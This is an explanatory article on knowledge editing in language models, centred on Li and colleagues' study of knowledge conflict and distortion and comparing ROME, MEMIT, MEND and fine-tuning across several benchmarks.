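# Zhoubo Li's paper on the pitfalls of knowledge editing, and research on editing side effects

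## How facts in a language model are edited and how edits are tested

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. It is useful because retraining is expensive and facts go out of date. For example, a model trained in 2019 may still name Theresa May as the British prime minister. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether such edits have unforeseen side effects. They found that when two edits concern the same fact, the earlier one can persist alongside the later one and leave the model inconsistent, which they call knowledge conflict. They also found that changing a fact and then changing it back does not restore the original relative probabilities of a question's correct answers, which they call knowledge distortion.

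Li and colleagues released the paper in October 2023 and presented it as a poster at ICLR 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Five of the six authors worked at Zhejiang University and the sixth at Tencent. Four of them, including Zhoubo Li, had already co-written a survey of the field, *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, May 2023). The survey set out the definitions and tests that the later paper criticises.

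### Facts, edits and four ways to make them

Researchers who study editing represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o), such as (France, capital, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, written (s, r, o → o*). Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, use the example (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball → baseball). Researchers often deliberately choose false edits like this one. If the model then answers "baseball", the answer almost certainly comes from the edit, because the model is very unlikely to have learned it in its original training.

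Li and colleagues tried four editing methods, all of which change the model's weights. They left out methods that do not, such as in-context editing, where the user states the new fact in the prompt. They ran the tests on GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, both small even for 2023.

Fine-tuning, the simplest of the four methods, is ordinary training on the new fact. Gradient descent adjusts the weights until the model completes the prompt with the new object. Li and colleagues change only one weight matrix in one layer (layer 1 in GPT2-XL, layer 21 in GPT-J). They set no limit on how much it can change, and nothing in the procedure protects other facts.

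MEND, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, uses a second, much smaller network to turn the same fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted weight change. The gradient from a single token is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal at its output. The small network transforms these vectors because transforming the full gradient would be impractical when one weight matrix in a large model can have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. To train the network, Mitchell and colleagues make an edit, then penalise the network if the model gets a rephrased version of the question wrong or if its predictions shift on an unrelated input. Each training step starts again from the unedited weights, so MEND is not trained to edit a model that has already been edited.

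ROME and MEMIT work differently. They compute the weight change from a theory of where the model stores facts.

### ROME's update

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They recorded the model's internal activations on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its clean value, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the subject's last token (a token is a word or piece of a word), recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect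 ran through the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time, and little through attention, which carries information between positions.

From this they hypothesized that a feed-forward block in the middle layers receives a vector that encodes a subject and outputs a vector that encodes the model's stored information about that subject. Under this hypothesis, the block's second weight matrix, W, acts as a store of keys and values, and multiplying W by a key k gives the value, Wk.

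To edit a fact is to add one new pair to the store, a key k* and a value v*, while disturbing the existing pairs as little as possible. Write K for the matrix of existing keys and V for the matrix of their values. ROME looks for the new weights Ŵ that keep ŴK as close as possible to V in squared error, under the strict condition that Ŵk* = v*. The problem has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

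Here C = KKᵀ measures how the existing keys vary together. Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column vector into a row. The numerator of Λ is the value the edit should produce, v*, minus the value the old weights produce, Wk*. The denominator is a single number. It cancels when Ŵ is multiplied by k*, so the result is Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which equals v*.

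The same multiplication shows that the output for any other key k moves in the direction v* − Wk* by the fraction (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*. That fraction is 1 for the edited key and close to 0 for keys unlike it, so the method can leave most facts unchanged. A key that resembles k* receives part of the edit, even if this is unintended.

To choose the key k*, ROME generates 50 short random pieces of text, puts the subject's name after each, reads the activation at the name's last token and averages the results. The relation and the object affect only the value v*. ROME uses gradient descent to find a v* that makes the model complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". A second term in the objective keeps the model's completions of "Michael Jordan is a" close to the original ones, so that the edit does not change what kind of thing the subject is.

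ROME stores a new fact under its subject. After an edit to a fact about Michael Jordan, a question that names him produces a key close to k* and retrieves the new value, but a question that starts from the fact's object produces a different key and retrieves the old value. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling edits "directional" and noting that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reversal need two separate edits. Similarly, if ROME records that Marie's husband is Jacques, it stores the fact under Marie, so the prompt "Jacques is the husband of" doesn't retrieve it because its key is Jacques.

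MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and divides the change among several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. In each layer it solves one least-squares problem over the old associations and the whole batch of new ones, with a setting, λ, that controls how heavily the old ones count. MEMIT drops ROME's strict condition that a new fact be stored exactly, so it stores new facts approximately, balancing them against the old ones. As in ROME, the keys encode subjects. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had the new answer right 96.7% of the time, against 21.0% for ROME applied one fact after another and 19.4% for MEND. Researchers still use MEMIT as a standard case, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) takes it as the representative method of its type.

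### The standard tests

Yao and colleagues' survey defines three properties that an edited model should have, and the Michael Jordan edit illustrates each.

- **Reliability:** the model gives the new object for the edited prompt. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" now yields "baseball".
- **Generalization:** it does the same for rewordings, such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?"
- **Locality**, also called specificity: its answers to unrelated questions stay as they were. Asked what sport Kobe Bryant plays, it still answers "basketball".

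The survey scores the first two by whether the new object is the model's most probable answer. CounterFact, the set of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, uses an easier standard that only requires the new object to be more probable than the old one. By that standard, ROME succeeded on 99.9% of edited prompts and 99.1% of rewordings on GPT-J, and it kept 78.9% of neighbouring facts, compared with 83.0% for the unedited model. Plain fine-tuning matched ROME on the edited prompts but kept only 10.3% of neighbouring facts.

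Locality is the weakest of these measurements, because the score depends heavily on which unrelated questions the tester picks. The other common dataset, zsRE, draws them at random from a wide range of facts. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered the zsRE score only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but it lowered the score on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects from 78.1% to 40.4%. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) put 2,000 zsRE locality questions to an unedited Llama 3 model and found that only about a third of the dataset's answers matched the model's own. If the tester scores locality against the dataset's answers, the other two-thirds can hardly show a loss, because the model's answers were marked wrong before the edit. The survey's definition avoids this problem by comparing the model's answers before and after the edit.

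Even tests on well-chosen neighbouring facts can miss damage from an edit. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They then put a statement of the edit before each of CounterFact's locality prompts, and ROME's score on GPT-J fell from 79% to 33%. Some of this drop comes from the wording of the prompts, because the unedited model's score also fell, from 83% to 63%, but the drop after a ROME edit was more than twice as large.

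All of these tests, including the improved one, examine each edit in isolation. Yao and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers edit the model, test it, and restore the original weights before making the next edit. In practice, edits would accumulate, and some would concern the same people and places. Li and colleagues' main criticism of earlier evaluations is that they ignore how accumulated edits interact.

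### What each critique varies

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, July 2023) tests how a single edit affects related facts. If Lionel Messi changes teams, for example, the league he plays in changes too, and probably his country of residence, while his mother stays the same. Cohen and colleagues call the set of facts that should change the ripple effect of the edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits and tests facts up to two steps away from each one. The editing methods they tried often left the implied facts unchanged.

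Li and colleagues tested pairs of edits that affect the same fact. In their example, the first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. Both edits specify who is married to Jacques, so only the later one should hold. Their distortion test also uses pairs of edits, but the second edit reverses the first.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, raised the number of edits instead. In January 2024 they drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts and wrote each sample into a single model, one fact after another. No subject appears twice in a sample, which they point out rules out knowledge conflict in Li and colleagues' sense, so the forgetting they observed cannot come from edits that contradict each other. A method that works for a thousand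 unrelated edits may still fail on two related ones, so neither test can replace the other.

Li and colleagues write that their paper "pioneers" the investigation of the pitfalls of editing. That claim is too strong if taken broadly, as their own references show. They cite Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, who had reported unwanted side effects five months earlier, and they credit Cohen and colleagues with inspiring one of their measures of distortion. The survey that four of them helped write has a section on side effects. It also includes tests of successive edits, in which ROME held up through 10 edits but had degraded by 100. When models were tested with reversed questions after an edit, ROME got 46% right on GPT-J and MEND got none.

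The narrower claim is better supported. Asking reversed questions after one edit tests whether the change carried over to the other side of the relation, but not what happens when a second edit, made from that side, contradicts the first. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues excluded a similar conflict by defining a valid batch of edits as one in which no subject has two different objects for the same relation, so a batch cannot assign Michael Jordan both baseball and soccer. Li and colleagues' pair of edits passes that check because one has Marie as its subject and the other has Jacques.

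## Edits that contradict each other or leave related facts unchanged

### Consequences of a single edit

RippleEdits scores an edited model on six criteria. Cohen and colleagues illustrate all six with one invented fact, that the musician Prince has a sibling named Nicholas Carminowe.

- **Logical generalization:** facts that follow from a rule about the relation should change. If Nicholas is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Nicholas's sibling.
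- **Compositionality I:** the model should combine the edit with what it knows about the new object. The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's profession.
- **Compositionality II:** the model should combine the edit with facts that lead to the subject. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the siblings of its founder now include Nicholas.
- **Subject aliasing:** the edit should hold under the subject's other names, such as Prince Roger Nelson.
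- **Preservation:** other correct answers should survive. Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
- **Relation specificity:** unrelated facts about the subject should stay the same, such as who Prince's mother is.

The paper's abstract gives the benchmark's size as 5,000 edits, but its data section lists only 4,000. Of these, 2,000 are real facts that had recently been added to Wikidata, a public database of triples. The other 2,000 are false, half of them about random subjects and half about popular ones.

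Before scoring a model, Cohen and colleagues discard every edit that failed and every question the model could not answer before the edit. For GPT-J, this left 76% of the questions about popular subjects but only about a third of the other questions. A low score therefore mostly reflects a failure to carry the edit over to related facts.

Even so, the weight-editing methods averaged only 38% to 66%. Subject aliasing, on which every method scored at least 86.8%, raises these averages. On GPT-2, ROME averaged 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on both kinds of compositionality. MEND did better on logical generalization (39.1%) and much worse on compositionality (17.0% and 13.6%).

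Popular subjects were especially hard. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that editing a well-known subject has more consequences. The benchmark's popular subjects average 115 Wikidata triples each, compared with 13 for the random ones.

Cohen and colleagues got the best results with in-context editing, introducing each new fact with the words "Imagine that". This method beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. It still had trouble with logical generalization. In a sample of 100 such questions, GPT-3 did not answer 49.

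When an edit does not carry over to related facts, the model usually doesn't give its original answer either. In 200 such failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave the original answer 20.5% of the time, abstained 45% of the time, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer the rest of the time.

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied why some related facts change after an edit and others don't. For an edited fact and a related one, they computed how the probability of each answer depends on each of the model's weights, then measured how similar the two patterns were. This similarity correlated with success on RippleEdits questions, with a coefficient of up to 0.85. Edits therefore seem to spread to facts that depend on the same weights, whether or not that makes logical sense. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a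 citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the edited statement and its negation had very similar patterns. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation, not a cause.

### Two edits that bear on the same fact

Li and colleagues built ConflictEdit from Wikidata to test what happens when a second edit should undo part of the first. The dataset has two kinds of edit pairs, with 2,500 of each for GPT-J.

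The Marie example is the reverse case. The first edit makes Jacques Marie's husband, and the second makes Maurice Jacques's wife. The old fact that Marie's husband is Jacques should then disappear, and the new fact is that Maurice's husband is Jacques.

The composite case involves a third fact that neither edit changes, which Li and colleagues call the tied fact. In their example, the tied fact is that Shakespeare's notable work is *Hamlet*. The first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the second changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. Li and colleagues expect the edited model to say that *Hamlet* is in German.

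They use three measures:

- **Conflict score** is the share of pairs for which the model finds the new fact more probable than the old one after both edits. The explicit version takes the new fact's probability from the second edit's own prompt ("Jacques's wife is", answer Maurice). The implicit version takes it from the consequence ("Maurice's husband is", answer Jacques).
- **Conflict magnitude** is (p₁ − p₂) / p₁, where p₁ is the probability of the old fact after the first edit and p₂ its probability after the second. A value of 100% means that the second edit removed the old fact completely, and 0 means that it had no effect.
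- **Tied fact damage** applies the same formula to the tied fact, so lower is better.

The results, in percent, were as follows.

| Method and model | Reverse: magnitude | Reverse: explicit score | Reverse: implicit score | Composite: magnitude | Composite: explicit score | Composite: implicit score | Tied fact damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on GPT2-XL | 71.11 | 80.28 | 15.20 | 64.28 | 75.45 | 57.65 | 88.75 |
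| MEND on GPT2-XL | 60.50 | 88.89 | 15.32 | 43.45 | 84.85 | 81.35 | 72.09 |
| ROME on GPT2-XL | −0.65 | 65.92 | 0.00 | 37.04 | 71.70 | 38.70 | 69.55 |
| MEMIT on GPT2-XL | −1.60 | 51.44 | 2.08 | −1.50 | 57.15 | 29.40 | 24.63 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-J | 97.20 | 99.60 | 4.16 | 88.98 | 96.68 | 88.92 | 89.97 |
| MEND on GPT-J | 60.72 | 88.92 | 6.40 | 63.99 | 83.04 | 73.52 | 42.95 |
| ROME on GPT-J | 0.06 | 56.84 | 0.00 | 39.27 | 77.60 | 29.24 | 81.02 |
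| MEMIT on GPT-J | −1.18 | 55.16 | 0.00 | 28.78 | 75.48 | 49.28 | 64.51 |

ROME's implicit scores in the reverse case are zero because it stores each fact under its subject. The first edit stores Jacques under the key for Marie. The second stores Maurice under the key for Jacques, which barely affects what the model retrieves for Marie, so the old fact keeps its probability. Neither edit stores anything under Maurice, so the implicit score compares a fact that no edit wrote ("Maurice's husband is Jacques") with one that the first edit wrote directly ("Marie's husband is Jacques"), and the old fact is always more probable. The explicit score compares two facts that ROME wrote directly, which may be why it is much closer to 50%.

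ROME can overwrite an earlier edit when the new edit uses the same key. In a comparison test, Li and colleagues changed the object twice for the same subject and relation. ROME's second edit reduced the old fact's probability by 97% on GPT2-XL and 94% on GPT-J.

According to the paper's text, MEND and MEMIT keep the old fact in the reverse case, but the table shows that ROME and MEMIT kept it, while MEND removed about 60% of the old fact's probability on both models.

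Fine-tuning removed most of the old fact, 71.11% on GPT2-XL and 97.20% on GPT-J, but its implicit scores were only 15.20% and 4.16%. It mostly erased the fact that Marie's husband is Jacques without adding the fact that Maurice's husband is Jacques. Li and colleagues take the high magnitudes as a sign that fine-tuning and MEND are better at detecting the reverse edit. General damage to the model would explain the fine-tuning results equally well, since fine-tuning also destroyed about 89% of the tied fact's probability in the composite case. A control pair with an unrelated second edit would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

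### How much of this is the reversal curse?

Li and colleagues suggest that ROME and MEMIT fail in the reverse case because of the reversal curse, a 2023 finding by Berglund and colleagues that models which learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". The implicit scores fit this explanation, since a model has to reverse "Jacques's wife is Maurice" to pass that test, and no method succeeded on more than 15.32% of pairs.

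On the same model and the same pairs, fine-tuning removed nearly all of the old fact, while ROME removed none of it. A better explanation for this large difference in conflict magnitude is where each method writes its change, since the reversal curse does not account for it.

Much of the reverse conflict is therefore the same failure that RippleEdits measures after one edit, since the second edit does not update a fact that logically follows from it. ConflictEdit adds the case where the outdated fact was itself inserted by an earlier edit. The model then contains two inserted facts that cannot both be true, although each edit appears successful when tested with its own prompt.

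### What the right answer would be

In the reverse case, the expected answer follows if each person has one spouse at a time. The composite case is less clear. Its rule lets us infer an author's language from the language of a work: if *Hamlet* is Shakespeare's notable work and its language is French, then Shakespeare wrote in French. Li and colleagues need the opposite inference, from Shakespeare's language to that of *Hamlet*, which doesn't follow because an author can write in two languages.

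The paper's other published example has the same problem. The tied fact is that Philip Leakey's mother is Mary Leakey. The first edit gives Mary a new spouse, and the second changes Philip's father to Andres Ehin. The expected answer is that Mary's spouse is Andres Ehin, but a child's parents need not be married. A low implicit score in the composite case may therefore reflect a questionable answer key as well as a bad edit.

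In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that this difficulty is general. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Under a classical theory from 1985, an agent faced with a contradiction should give up the beliefs that explain and inform the least, but philosophers have not agreed on how to identify them. New information also often leaves several possibilities open. If Obama and Trudeau turned out to have the same nationality, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else.

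The *Hamlet* pair leaves at least three possibilities. *Hamlet* could be in German, Shakespeare could have written in two languages, or someone else could have written *Hamlet*. A person would choose by asking who made the claim and on what evidence, but an edit usually contains only a prompt and an answer. Hase and colleagues say that a rational choice also depends on what the model already believes, and they knew of no editing study that had taken this into account.

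RippleEdits has a similar ambiguity. Cohen and colleagues say that a new sibling should not change who Prince's mother is. But under one of their rules for generating questions, siblings share a mother, which would give Prince the mother of his new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem with fathers in *ChainEdit*. If an edit makes A and B siblings, either A takes B's father or B takes A's, and the edit does not determine which.

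But edits can fail even when the correct answers are not in dispute. Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata facts, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to provide the exact probabilities that should follow from each edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the correct ones.

The damage to tied facts also has a simpler explanation than belief revision, at least for ROME. In both published examples, the tied fact has the same subject as the second edit. Because ROME changes the value stored under that subject, an edit to Shakespeare's language can disturb what the model retrieves about his works. Storage by subject doesn't explain the composite case, though, where ROME's second edit also removed 37% to 39% of the old fact even though *Hamlet* and Shakespeare should have different keys.

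### Using logical rules to prevent conflicts

Li and colleagues proposed using logical rules to detect conflicts before editing. *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the same laboratory, describes a system that does this. The system keeps a knowledge graph, a database of subject-relation-object triples, alongside the language model. A small language model turns the user's request into a triple, and a controller checks it against the graph. If the graph has a different object for the same subject and relation, the system retrieves the weight change it saved from the earlier edit, subtracts it from the model's weights, and then makes the new edit.

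For relations that have an inverse, the system also writes the inverse fact. After the first edit in the Marie example, it would record both that Marie's husband is Jacques and that Jacques's wife is Marie. The second edit then contradicts a recorded fact, so the controller can detect the conflict. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case in which the system rolls back an outdated marriage. Their published algorithm has no explicit step for deleting the other half of the old pair. In this example, that half is the entry for Marie's husband, which is the fact ROME failed to remove in ConflictEdit.

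After edits to a set of facts about American politicians, GPT-J answered 58.1% of reversed questions correctly with MEMIT alone and 95.7% with OneEdit using MEMIT. For Qwen2-7B, a newer model, the figures were 66.5% and 92.3%. This improvement is partly guaranteed, because OneEdit also stores the inverse facts that the reversed questions test.

In the rollback test, three users in turn changed the same fact in GPT-J. MEMIT alone kept only 32.8% of unrelated answers unchanged, compared with 98.3% for OneEdit with MEMIT. But adding OneEdit lowered success on the edit itself from 98.7% to 83.2%. Zhang and colleagues illustrated reverse conflicts only with a case study, so OneEdit has no scores on ConflictEdit's pairs.

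Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CollabEdit*, studied what happens when several organizations edit their own copies of a model and a server merges the copies. Two organizations may assign different objects to the same subject and relation in the same round. Zheng and colleagues keep one of the two edits, for example the one that arrived first, and strengthen it with related facts. Across 1,000 conflicting pairs, the kept edit's success rate rose from 37% to 77.6%. They assume that conflicts between rounds resolve themselves because the later edit overwrites the earlier one. Li and colleagues' results support this for ROME, but when MEMIT edited the same subject and relation twice in GPT2-XL, the second edit removed only 32% of the old fact's probability. Zheng and colleagues leave composite conflicts to future work.

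ChainEdit uses rules to update the facts that follow from a single edit. Dong and colleagues extracted 3,120 candidate rules from Wikidata and kept those that a language model rated as generally true. For example, when an edit changes Alice's father to Carol, the system prompts the model for Carol's spouse and edits Alice's mother to match. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, ChainEdit raised logical generalization on the popular part of RippleEdits from 18.6% to 58.7%. As with OneEdit, some of the gain comes from the researchers choosing rules for the relations that the benchmark tests.

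The improvement also exposed a weakness in MEMIT. Its success on the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, which Dong and colleagues trace to interference between edits with the same subject. The new facts about Alice's father and mother share the key k but need different values, v₁ and v₂. If MEMIT fits both by least squares with equal weight, and we ignore the old associations, the best fit is Wk = (v₁ + v₂) / 2, which matches neither value. A modified version, MEMIT-Merge, brought success back up to 98.2%, with logical generalization at 61.5%.

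### Newer models

Dong and colleagues' baseline results show that the problem persists in newer models. Without added rules, MEMIT scored 18.6% on logical generalization with Llama-3-8B and 22.1% with the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Missing background knowledge was not the main cause. When the researchers kept only questions whose intermediate facts Llama already knew, MEMIT-Merge still scored 19.5%, and stating the intermediate fact in the prompt raised its score only to 33.1%.

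In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEdit, a newer weight-editing method, to edit 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. When the edited models answered open-ended questions, 30% of the observed failures involved contradictions between updated and related knowledge. They also report that as the number of training examples grew, accuracy on direct questions levelled off or fell while accuracy on reversed questions stayed high. They take this to mean that contradictory knowledge survived. That interpretation is doubtful because they also say that an edit should change the answers to reversed questions, so high accuracy on those questions would mean that the edit had carried over.

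Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, report a gap of up to 24 points between scores on edited facts and on their consequences. They tested only GPT-2 models, so we can't tell from this result whether newer models show the same gap. The edits also often failed. On one of the two datasets, neither ROME nor fine-tuning produced a single exact match on the edited facts. Cohen and colleagues' filter would have excluded such cases. On the other dataset, a third method, which changes individual neurons, scored 1.34 on the edited facts and 14.26 on their consequences. A failed edit can hardly have produced the correct consequences, so at least some of the questions probably test what the model already knew. One sample question asks for Carl Sagan's occupation, based on a rule about web pages that share a thumbnail image.

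## Whether changing a fact back restores the model

Many questions have more than one correct answer. Wikidata, for example, lists five institutions where James J. Lovelace studied, including the United States Military Academy and Indiana University. Editing a model to favor one answer can make it less likely to give the others, even though they are still true. RippleEdits tests for this after a single edit, using a criterion called preservation. Li and colleagues tested whether it also happens when a second edit reverses the first.

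Their dataset, RoundEdit, contains questions with up to nine correct answers each. The first edit replaces one correct answer, the target o₁, with a wrong one, o\*. The second changes it back:

(s, r, o₁ → o\*), then (s, r, o\* → o₁)

In the Lovelace case, the target is the United States Army Command and General Staff College, and the wrong answer is the Cranbrook Educational Community. If the second edit undid the first, every correct answer would return to its original probability. Li and colleagues would also accept a model that performs better than the original.

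### Measuring the difference

They use three measures:

- **Distortion** is the change in the balance among the correct answers. The probabilities of the correct answers are rescaled to sum to 1, which gives a distribution P before the edits and Q after them. With M = (P + Q) / 2, the distortion is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M). It is 0 when P and Q are identical.
- **Ignore rate** is the share of correct answers, leaving out the target, that are less probable than they were in the original model.
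- **Failure rate** is the share of questions with an ignore rate above 0.5.

Suppose three correct answers start with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 and end with 0.70, 0.15 and 0.12. The first is the target. One of the other two fell, so the ignore rate is 0.5, which is not high enough to count as a failure. Rescaled to sum to 1, the probabilities go from 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 to about 0.72, 0.15 and 0.12, a divergence of about 0.028. The third answer became more probable, so it does not add to the ignore rate, but its share of the total fell, which adds to the distortion.

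RoundEdit has an easy split and a hard split, each with 2,500 questions. In the easy split, the target is close in meaning to the other correct answers, so strengthening it might strengthen them too, while in the hard split it is more distant. This distinction is hard to see in the published examples, where Lovelace's five institutions are an easy case and five awards won by Uri Avnery are a hard one.

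### Results

The table gives success, ignore rate and failure rate in percent. The distortion values also appear to be multiplied by 100, since the divergence cannot exceed 1. On that scale, the example above scores 2.8. Multi-Label Edit is the remedy Li and colleagues propose.

| Method and model | Success: easy | Success: hard | Distortion: easy | Distortion: hard | Ignore rate: easy | Ignore rate: hard | Failure rate: easy | Failure rate: hard |
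|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on GPT2-XL | 89.50 | 90.06 | 6.47 | 11.38 | 74.47 | 80.83 | 72.24 | 80.82 |
| MEND on GPT2-XL | 78.22 | 80.50 | 6.48 | 9.73 | 87.86 | 90.56 | 86.88 | 89.36 |
| ROME on GPT2-XL | 99.82 | 99.86 | 7.78 | 14.86 | 67.41 | 74.38 | 64.60 | 73.68 |
| MEMIT on GPT2-XL | 86.44 | 88.12 | 5.94 | 10.29 | 49.98 | 53.38 | 45.36 | 50.12 |
| MEMIT with Multi-Label Edit on GPT2-XL | 83.62 | 86.64 | 3.05 | 2.67 | 4.66 | 2.67 | 1.72 | 1.12 |
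| Fine-tuning on GPT-J | 99.96 | 100.0 | 9.59 | 16.12 | 96.43 | 97.48 | 96.56 | 97.32 |
| MEND on GPT-J | 99.44 | 99.12 | 8.55 | 14.35 | 90.96 | 87.64 | 90.68 | 86.56 |
| ROME on GPT-J | 99.66 | 99.80 | 6.91 | 13.95 | 67.35 | 78.98 | 65.56 | 77.60 |
| MEMIT on GPT-J | 99.52 | 99.72 | 6.44 | 13.50 | 56.91 | 72.03 | 53.52 | 70.44 |
| MEMIT with Multi-Label Edit on GPT-J | 93.96 | 80.34 | 2.11 | 2.72 | 2.48 | 3.84 | 0.80 | 1.12 |

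On GPT-J's easy split, fine-tuning failed on 96.56% of questions, MEND on 90.68%, ROME on 65.56% and MEMIT on 53.52%. Li and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT have mechanisms that limit the disturbance. These failure rates support that conclusion, but the distortion scores on GPT2-XL do not, because ROME has the highest distortion of any method on both splits. Fine-tuning and MEND may score better on that model partly because their edits succeed less often and weak edits change little.

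Another weakness of the ignore rate is that it counts any fall in an answer's probability, however small, so an answer that goes from 0.2000 to 0.1999 counts as ignored. If the two edits only shifted probabilities slightly and at random, the ignore rate would be about 50%. MEMIT's rates on the easy split, 49.98% and 56.91%, are close to that. Its distortion scores are better evidence that the balance among the answers changed.

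### Why the second edit does not undo the first

The second edit's objective is to make the target probable, and it doesn't include the target's original probability or the other correct answers. Since the probabilities of all possible answers sum to at most 1, raising one answer's probability far enough must lower others. If the target in the example had ended at 0.90, the other two correct answers could have had at most 0.10 between them, down from 0.30 at the start.

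For ROME, we can work out what the two edits do together. Let a = C⁻¹k\* / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*), so that aᵀk\* = 1. The first edit adds (v₁ − Wk\*)aᵀ to the weights, where v₁ is the value that produces the wrong answer. The key k\* now retrieves v₁, so the second edit adds (v₂ − v₁)aᵀ, where v₂ is the value that produces the target. The sum is

(v₂ − Wk\*)aᵀ

and v₁ has cancelled out. Both edits have the same subject, and ROME reads the key before the weights it changes, so the key stays the same apart from the random text placed before the subject. The final weights are therefore those of a single edit from the original model straight to v₂. They match the original weights only if v₂ equals the original value, Wk\*, and ROME does not look for that value. The wrong answer matters only if it affects which v₂ gradient descent finds.

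This suggests that ROME's distortion comes mostly from how it writes the final answer rather than from damage left by the first edit. Editing the original model directly to an answer it already treats as correct could test this for all four methods, but Li and colleagues did not include this control.

### Multi-Label Edit

Multi-Label Edit uses MEMIT, which can write many facts at once, to insert three correct answers together. On GPT-J, it cut the failure rate from 53.52% to 0.80% on the easy split and from 70.44% to 1.12% on the hard split.

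Much of this improvement is to be expected, because the method trains on answers that the metric then scores. If a question has three correct answers, the method can train on all three. The low ignore rates mean that nearly all the other correct answers ended up at least as probable as before. That would also happen if the method had inflated their probabilities, so the rates don't show that the model returned to its original state. Distortion on GPT-J's easy split fell from 6.44 to 2.11, so the original balance did not fully return. The method is better understood as a way to write a list of answers into the model, which requires the user to have that list.

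It also made edits less reliable. On GPT-J, success fell from 99.52% to 93.96% on the easy split and from 99.72% to 80.34% on the hard split. The interference that Dong and colleagues found in MEMIT may explain this, since the three answers share a key and MEMIT has to compromise between their values. The compromise should work less well when the answers are distant, which fits GPT-J's larger loss on the hard split. But on GPT2-XL, success fell by less on the hard split (1.5 points) than on the easy one (2.8 points).

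### Is the change irreversible?

The paper's abstract says that editing can "irrevocably warp" a model's knowledge, while the main text uses the more cautious phrase "potentially irreversible damage". RoundEdit shows only that re-editing toward the old answer does not restore the model. A simpler way to undo an edit is to subtract the saved update, as OneEdit does in its rollback. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the edited matrix as the original matrix plus an update, so subtracting the update recovers the original weights up to rounding error. ROME's update is the product of two vectors, so it takes little space to store.

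Subtracting an update is less exact when other edits have followed it. Suppose Δ₁ is the first update and a later edit made the key k₂ retrieve v₂. After we subtract Δ₁, k₂ retrieves v₂ − Δ₁k₂. The difference, Δ₁k₂, is small if the two edits have dissimilar keys, but it could matter if they concern the same subject. Subtracting every update restores the original model either way.

A saved copy of the original weights also restores the model, and Li and colleagues had one, since their published code begins by measuring the original model. The word "irrevocably" could therefore apply only to someone who has neither the original weights nor a record of the edits, such as a user who downloads a model that a stranger has tampered with.

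### Reversing edits without the original weights

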